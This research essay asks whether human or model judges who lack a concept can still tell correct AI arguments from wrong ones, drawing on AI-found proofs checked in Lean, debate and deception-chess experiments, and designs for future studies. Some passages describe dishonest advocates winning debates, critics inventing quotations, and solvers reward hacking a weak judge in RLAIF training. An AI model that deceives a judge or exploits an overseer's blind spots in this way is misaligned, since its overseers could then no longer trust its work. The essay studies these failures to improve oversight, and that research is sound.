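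Moshkovitz also made progress on the first evening, when she asked OpenAI's model Astra to state two properties of one component and it assembled them from claims scattered across the paper. Twenty-four days after the release, Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, listed a talk by her on the proof. Within a month she had gone from bewilderment to presenting it, with a machine as her tutor, though a talk does not show how much of the argument she had mastered.

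Other proofs have taken longer to understand. In September, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Two weeks later, *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense* (Landymore, 2026) reported that mathematicians were still trying to understand the argument. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no explanatory paper. Alpöge at first claimed that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reported that this was a joke and the true figure was 60,000.

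Someone who read 20 of those pages every day would need more than eight years to finish. The length would be an obstacle even if every page used only familiar concepts, so it belongs with the earlier discussion of the effort that checking takes. The proof may also get shorter, since Alpöge suspects that most of it is unnecessary. The times therefore reflect how badly the machines explained their arguments as much as how strange the ideas were. A model that wrote as clearly as O'Donnell might have saved the Unique Games specialists weeks.

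All of these students were experts in the subject who had read the relevant literature for years. Their progress shows how fast experts can learn a little beyond what their field already knows. A supervisor from outside the field would first have to learn what the students knew at the start.

### New ideas or new combinations of old ones

If the proofs only rearranged known ideas, they would provide little evidence about concepts that humans lack. Mathematicians' first impressions differ from proof to proof.

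*On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes an AI proof that extends earlier work by the paper's author, Henry Yuen. The proof concerns how fast cooperating players who share quantum entanglement lose their chance of winning every copy of a game as they play more copies at once. Yuen proved in 2016 that this chance falls at least at a polynomial rate. The AI proved that it falls exponentially, starting from Yuen's argument and adding techniques to get past its limits. This kind of novelty is probably the easiest for a specialist to learn, because the specialist already knows most of the background.

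*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Other number theorists were already discussing what its new ideas might make possible. The proof could both rely on known theory and add to it. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that a problem's reputation for being hard can discourage people from working on it, and he expects language models to find more "easy" solutions to such problems. People already had the concepts needed for those solutions but had not given the problems enough attention.

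The code in the Unique Games proof is the best candidate for a new concept, because a leading specialist did not recognize it. But she could identify it as a code and describe how the proof builds it recursively. She found the construction bizarre, and much of her complaint was about how badly the paper was written. She also suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist. If so, people might not need the machine's concept to understand why the conjecture is true.

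These opinions are biased, because experts can comment only on the parts they have managed to read. The strangest parts of a 60,000-page argument are probably ones that nobody has described yet. Mathematics is also easier to teach than many subjects, because Lean requires every new term to be defined using earlier definitions. A reader can always see exactly what a term means and lacks only a sense of its purpose. A direction among AlphaZero's activations has no such definition, and neither would whatever leads an AI to judge an experiment promising.

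### Accepting a proof and recognizing that it is correct

Mathematicians accepted many of these results before they understood them. Fortnow had not verified the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis but thought it safe to treat the hypothesis as false. Yuen presumed the quantum proof was correct because it reportedly had a Lean version, but expected to need time to digest it. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the Navier–Stokes result.

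The Riemann proof shows most clearly what such a check involves. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains, the code first has to compile, which means that Lean finds no gap in the logic. Experts then compile it with independent versions of Lean, in case the proof exploits a bug in one of them. Another program, called a comparator, looks for tricks such as redefining a symbol so that the theorem becomes trivial. Torres relates these checks to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted shortly before:

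1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the stated theorem?
4. Does it depend on a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks each step?

The organizations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof the day after its release, although nobody could yet explain it.

Machines answer most of these questions, but a person has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one, which requires understanding the theorem but not the proof. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider checked that the Lean statement expressed a slightly weaker form of the intended result, and offered no verdict on the proof. Even that check required knowing what an exponential running time is.

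Accepting a result because "the code compiles" supports the argument that people can judge by familiar consequences. A formal check can also confirm results that ordinary testing can't. Szeider calculated that the fastest version of OpenAI's algorithm merely tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store, so nobody could confirm the result by running the program and timing it.

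However, it does not measure recognition accuracy, since a mathematician who trusts Lean would accept the Riemann proof without reading a line of it. In the earlier formula, a formal check raises g, the judge's accuracy on questions whose decisive step the judge cannot follow, perhaps almost to 1. It does not change u, the share of questions the judge can follow. Maksym Radziwill of New York University made a similar complaint to Quanta, saying that mathematics is about why things are true and that the proof does not explain this.

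These cases also don't show how experts would have judged the arguments unaided, because the Lean code usually arrived with the proof. Experts might have judged them badly. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong, so a mathematician who received 60,000 unreadable pages without a formal check would have had good reason to ignore them, even though this proof was correct.

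A human proof released on the same day suggests that reading is an unreliable way to check a proof even when the concepts are familiar. Alessandro Masullo of Stanford University had written 940 pages on a more general form of the hypothesis without using AI. Ravi Vakil, who posted the draft, said that Brian Conrad had studied it closely for months and that it looked good so far. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Even if those problems can be fixed, months of expert reading had given far less assurance than Lean gave for the machine's proof in a day.

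Formal checking requires a statement that both people and computers can interpret. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated this way before anyone has a proof. Nobody has written a comparable statement for "this model will not deceive its users" or "this experiment measures what its designers intend," so a developer cannot rely on a compiler to check an unfamiliar argument for such a claim. The people responsible would have to learn the argument's concepts, find another test, or postpone the decision.

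## Experiments that would take away concepts instead of facts

None of the experiments described so far gave the same arguments to two groups of judges who differed only in whether they had the concept needed to answer the question. Such an experiment would have to take the concept away from some judges while still showing them the evidence, and the researchers would have to know the right answer. Four existing methods come close to meeting these requirements.

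| Design | What the judge lacks | How researchers know the answer | Can the judge learn the concept during the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented subjects | An idea that exists only in the experiment | They wrote the rules | Yes, if an advocate can explain it briefly |
| Chess advice | Strategic ideas and the skill to calculate moves | A strong chess program | Yes, over a long game or many positions |
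| Students before a course | What the course teaches | Teachers and textbooks | Yes, from the debate itself |
| Models trained without a subject or period | Whatever the missing text would have taught | Present-day knowledge | Only within one conversation, since each new one starts afresh |

### Invented subjects

If researchers invent a subject, they can be sure that no judge has seen it before. An experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 used three imaginary continents. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write a page about each continent's politics, history and unsolved problems, and then generated 106 questions. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a trading league. The blockade had strengthened it, because the league learned to smelt iron while its rival lost 60% of its toll revenue.

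Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could both see the page, argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge saw only the transcript, but it could ask another copy of the model whether the page supported a particular claim. That copy answered "yes," "no" or "not addressed." The table shows the percentage of debates that the dishonest advocate won.

| Claims the judge could check | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
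|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large judge (70 billion parameters) | 1.9 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Small judge (8 billion parameters) | 18.6 | 21.4 | 26.1 | 23.0 | – |

The last column is based on 39 judgments and the others on 318 each. A little checking made both judges worse. With two checks, the large judge's wrong verdicts rose from 6 to 30.

The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without fact checks but incorrectly with them. In about 60% of the large judge's cases, the fact-checking model had rejected a claim by the honest advocate that was at least roughly true. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute." The text said that the government had paid and didn't mention a dispute, but the fact-checking model answered "no." In about 80% of the small judge's cases, the judge had confirmed a true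 but irrelevant statement by the dishonest advocate and then sided with that advocate.

The small judge had a fact but misjudged its bearing on the question. Weak reasoning explains this mistake better than a missing concept does, because blockades, tolls and iron are familiar ideas. The large judge's 98% accuracy is also odd, since it knew nothing about the continents. The honest arguments may have been easy to recognize, or the wording of the answers may have revealed which one was correct. A score for a judge who saw only the question and the two answers would have helped to separate these explanations, but the published results don't include one.

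To take away a concept, researchers would have to invent rules as well as history. Suppose the advocates argue about whether a ring of colored beads will break when heated, and every judge can see the ring. A ring breaks if it is "taut," a property that depends on two simpler invented properties, which in turn depend on patterns in the order of the beads. Half of the judges spend an afternoon practicing with these properties, and the other half spend it on an unrelated invented subject. The layers are important because if "taut" only meant "has more red beads than blue," the honest advocate could explain it in one sentence, and the judge would have been missing a fact rather than a concept.

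Judges might also use familiar concepts that serve the same purpose. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tries to prevent this by banning words. In the first stage of its test, a model fails if its answer contains "energy," "force," "friction" or any of dozens of other terms, even if the answer mentions the concept only to say that it does not apply. A word list is easy to enforce, but a model that writes "the tendency to slow down" may still be reasoning with the concept of friction.

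### Chess advice with the whole board in view

A weak chess player can see every piece and still not know which of two moves is better. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) described a game in which a weak player faced a computer with advice from three stronger players, two of whom secretly wanted the player to lose.

The player won that game but afterward thought there was a 70% chance that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one. In a second game, a player who was new to chess had stronger advisers and lost. Near the end, the honest adviser said that capturing a rook would be a horrible blunder, but time was short and the player captured it. Yet this player was sure that one of the dishonest advisers was lying and, after learning that there were two, identified the other with 90% confidence.

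Winning is a poor measure of how well players recognize liars, because the winner trusted the wrong person while the loser identified both liars. Following the honest adviser isn't a good measure either. In the first game, the honest adviser recommended a mistaken queen move, a dishonest adviser argued against it, and the player rightly chose the alternative. The dishonest advisers had also suggested mostly good moves in the first half of the game to gain trust.

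Zane worried that dishonest advisers seemed to have a greater advantage in the second game, where the skill gap was wider. The advisers could rarely discuss specific move sequences with a beginner, so they argued about general principles, which made it harder for the honest adviser to justify good advice. Two games are too few to confirm this pattern.

One commenter proposed asking about single moves on which strong players agree and weak players are unsure. An online challenge, *AI debate*, has a similar format. Weaker players read an argument between two "AIs" about a position, without a computer and preferably without moving the pieces. Each position gives one verdict, which can be checked with a chess program.

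The drawback of chess is that a weak player lacks both strategic ideas and the ability to calculate. A player may reject a good sacrifice because they do not know the idea of giving up a piece for lasting pressure, or because they cannot calculate the five moves it takes for the benefit to appear. Researchers could separate these causes by teaching the idea to some judges and letting others try out the moves on a board. They would also have to limit the length of the debate, because with enough time the advocates could play the position out to the end and the judge would not need the idea.

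### Students before and after a course

The studies of students reading proofs and children discussing angular speed tested people who had not mastered a subject, but neither gave them opposing advocates before and after they learned the subject. Physics teachers can already check whether a course has worked by using a concept inventory, a set of questions, often about everyday situations, that shows whether a student uses a particular concept.

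*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) used a new concept inventory with 21 questions on Galilean relativity, the principle that the laws of motion are the same on a steadily moving ship as on land. If a sailor on the ship drops a ball from the top of the mast, the ball keeps the ship's forward motion and, air resistance aside, lands at the foot of the mast. Many people expect it to fall behind. An advocate could tell the judge everything about the ship and the ball and still exploit this expectation, so judges' accuracy before the course might be below 50%.

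Researchers should decide at random who takes the course first, because students who choose to study physics differ from those who do not. The others could meanwhile take a course of the same length on electric circuits, so that both groups get the same general practice in physics. The debates should use situations that appear in neither the course nor the inventory, and judges should not learn the correct answers until the experiment ends.

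AI advocates would need checking too. The researchers asked three models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each of the 21 questions 30 times. The questions were not yet public, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Their reliability varied unpredictably from one question to the next. An AI advocate assigned the right answer might therefore explain it badly on some questions, and the judge would then seem to lack a concept that the advocate had not explained properly.

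### Judge models that never read about a subject

Researchers can control what text a language model is trained on, but not what a person has read. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of the same size from scratch, some on data filtered to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on general tests, so one of each would be close to a matched pair of judges.

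The filtered models seem to have lacked facts more than concepts. O'Brien and colleagues tested them on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and they did well when they could read the abstract. This was partly by design, because the researchers had asked for questions that non-experts would find trivial with the abstract. A test for a missing concept would need a passage that contains the evidence but leaves the judge to interpret it.

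Teaching a filtered model the whole subject was much harder. The filtered models substantially resisted even further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. Researchers who need a judge that has the concept may therefore do better to use the unfiltered model than to retrain a filtered one.

A judge can also score well on the biology questions without understanding the biology. On the original four-option test, always choosing the longest answer gives 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien's team dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and a debate experiment would need to do the same. Its designers would also have to train the judge models to hold a conversation, which nobody has done yet.

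Other models are trained only on old text, so they lack later ideas. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. The training text of the smaller *GPT-1905* ends before Einstein's 1905 papers, so it includes Max Planck's early work but not special relativity or the photon. Advocates could ask a judge like *GPT-1905* whether a faint violet light can knock faster electrons out of a metal than a bright green one. It can, because each photon's energy depends on the light's color, not its brightness. A judge with only the wave theory of light would probably favor the bright light, even when given a full table of measurements.

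Later knowledge can leak into these models. Talkie, for example, turned out to contain some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a test of 2,344 events, partly to check whether their model had knowledge from after its cutoff. A test of events might not reveal a later concept that had leaked in, so experimenters would need to test for the concept separately.

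A model can also learn part of a new idea during the test. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of computer programs and asked them to write others. The models' correct programs were all single lines or small changes to the examples. Given a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet, one model, talkie, wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Researchers can erase a model's learning, unlike a person's, by starting a new conversation.

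A fair comparison is harder to find. Levine's team trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture on text from the web. Talkie did worse than the twin on average, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 only halved the gap. The researchers suspect that errors in the scanned text and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest. Anyone who compared the two models as judges might therefore mistake the effects of these other differences for the effects of missing concepts. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out that no available historical model differs from a modern one only in its cutoff. They also warn that telling a modern model to act as if it knew less does not reliably remove what it knows.

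Closely related models would help, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families, including Ranke-4B (cutoffs from 1913 to 1946) and ChronoGPT (one version for each year from 1999 to 2024). But even neighboring versions differ by everything published between their cutoffs. It would be cleaner to take two copies of a model trained on old text, then train one on an explanation of photons and the other on an equally long text about something unrelated.

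Results from models may still not apply to people. Carro and colleagues found that the same debates that made human judges more accurate did little to improve the accuracy of most of the weaker models.

### Taking away reasoning steps

Researchers can make a judge much weaker without taking away any of its concepts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its solution. Models trained this way tend to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. In the debate version, a critic attacked each solution and was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution. A longer version let the solver reply.

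In one experiment, the researchers turned off the judge's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and limited its answer to fewer than fifty words. This judge's verdicts held up best during training when it saw the solution, the criticism and the reply, less well without the reply, and worst with only the solution. Preliminary runs with the full-strength judge had shown no benefit from the reply. The solver trained with the weakened judge and a reply was nearly as accurate as one trained with the full-strength judge and no reply.

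In the transcripts, the solver's reply seemed to help by bringing the judge back to the mathematical details, although the replies also relied on capital letters and accusations. Without a reply, the critic often invented quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and easily swayed the weakened judge.

The restrictions took away computation. Flash Lite can solve about two thirds of these problems itself, so it presumably knows what a prime number or a right angle is, and turning off its chain of thought does not change that. The experiment therefore supports the view that more argument can make up for a judge's limited time to think, but it does not show whether a reply would help a judge that had never learned what "prime" means. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and solver have similar architectures and training data, and that the gap between people and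 a superhuman AI may lead to different kinds of failure.

### Evidence and concept in one experiment

Researchers could separate the effect of seeing evidence from the effect of knowing a concept by varying both in one experiment. They would randomly assign judges to four groups, all with the same questions and advocates. Two groups would see the evidence and two would not, and one group in each pair would have learned the concept. The recognition accuracies in this table are invented and given in percent.

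| | Evidence shown | Evidence hidden | Effect of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept taught | 90 | 84 | 6 |
| Concept not taught | 62 | 56 | 6 |
| Effect of concept | 28 | 28 | |

In this example, seeing the evidence raises accuracy by 6 percentage points, and having the concept raises it by 28. The usual hidden-text experiment measures only the group with 84% accuracy, but a supervisor who can read everything and lacks the concept belongs in the group with 62%. The experiment would therefore overstate that supervisor's accuracy by 22 points. This pattern would support the critics of restricted judges.

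People who trust restricted judges would expect judges who have the concept to score more like 90% with the text and 84% with it hidden, and judges who lack the concept to score more like 86% and 80%. Judges without the concept would do nearly as well because the advocates had explained it in familiar terms, or because the judges had relied on consequences they understood. The hidden-text score of 84% would then slightly underestimate the 86% scored by judges who have the evidence but lack the concept.

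The effects of the evidence and the concept may not simply add up. Suppose judges who had the concept scored 90% with the evidence and 70% without it, while judges who lacked the concept scored 55% either way. The evidence would add 20 points for judges who had the concept and nothing for the others, as with the blue test strip. This would be especially bad for oversight, because giving supervisors fuller access to an AI's work would not help them until they had learned the concept.

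The length of the lesson also matters to the dispute. If two hours of teaching raised the untaught judges who can see the evidence from 62% to 88%, a missing concept would mostly add to the work of checking, as defenders of restricted judges argue. If forty hours raised them only to 66%, that argument would be much weaker.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measures the evidence half of the table for model judges without advocates. In one example, an assistant said that the passages it had found did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the same judge could also see the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

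On one collection of such cases, showing three judges the source raised their balanced accuracy by about 20 points, from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items that a judge flags and the share of sound items that it passes. The judges differed from one another by only about 2 points. The gain from the source is much larger than the 6 points in the invented table, probably because no advocate was there to quote the missing passage. In one test, a judge shown only the most relevant 11% of the source found almost as many errors as it did with the whole text.

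Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions before running their experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 50 were right about the direction of the result, but only 32 met the numerical target. The two sides in the dispute about restricted judges should also predict numbers in advance. Both probably expect a missing concept to do some harm, so predicting only the direction would not distinguish their positions.

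### Running the comparison

If every judge reads the same transcripts, any difference between the groups comes from the judges. But a good advocate would explain more to someone who lacks the concept, so fixed transcripts could make the untaught groups score lower than they would in a live debate. Researchers could run the experiment once with fixed transcripts and once with live debates. Each of the four groups also needs some judges who answer without advocates, as a baseline.

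If only 80% of the taught judges learn the concept from the lesson, and the rest score like untaught judges, the 28-point effect will look like about 22 points. A short test after the lesson would show how many judges learned the concept.

The number of judgments needed depends on the size of the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between accuracies p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

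n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 84% against 74%, this is 7.84 × 0.3268 / 0.01, or about 256 judgments per group.

| What the researchers want to detect | Judgments per group |
|---|---|
| 84% against 56% (the concept, in the invented table) | 38 |
| 84% against 74% | 256 |
| 90% against 84% (the evidence, in the invented table) | 489 |
| Evidence worth 10 points more with the concept than without it | about 550 |

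Carro's debate condition had 92 judgments. With that many per group, researchers could reliably detect only a drop of at least about 17 points from 84%. A fairly small experiment could therefore detect a large effect of missing concepts, but showing that the effect is small would require a large experiment.

These figures assume that every judgment is independent. If each person judges eight debates and verdicts from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the number of judgments needed rises by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7. Each group would then need about 435 judgments, or 55 people, for a total of 220 people across the four groups.

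### The experimenter must have the concept

All of these designs require an experimenter who has the concept the judge lacks. Someone has to write questions that depend on it, prepare the lesson, and confirm the untaught judges do not already know it. So the experiments can use only concepts that at least one person understands and can teach. The work on AlphaZero comes closest to an exception, because the program supplied both the examples and the answers, but nobody could check whether a grandmaster had learned the machine's concept or a similar human one.

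Researchers can still look for a trend by measuring how accurate untaught judges are on concepts that take one hour, ten hours and a hundred hours to teach. If accuracy falls steadily as the concepts get harder, it would be reasonable to expect even lower accuracy on concepts that no human has. If accuracy stays level because advocates can always make their point in familiar terms, there would be more reason for optimism, although the advocates could have borrowed from human explanations, which wouldn't exist for concepts that no human has.
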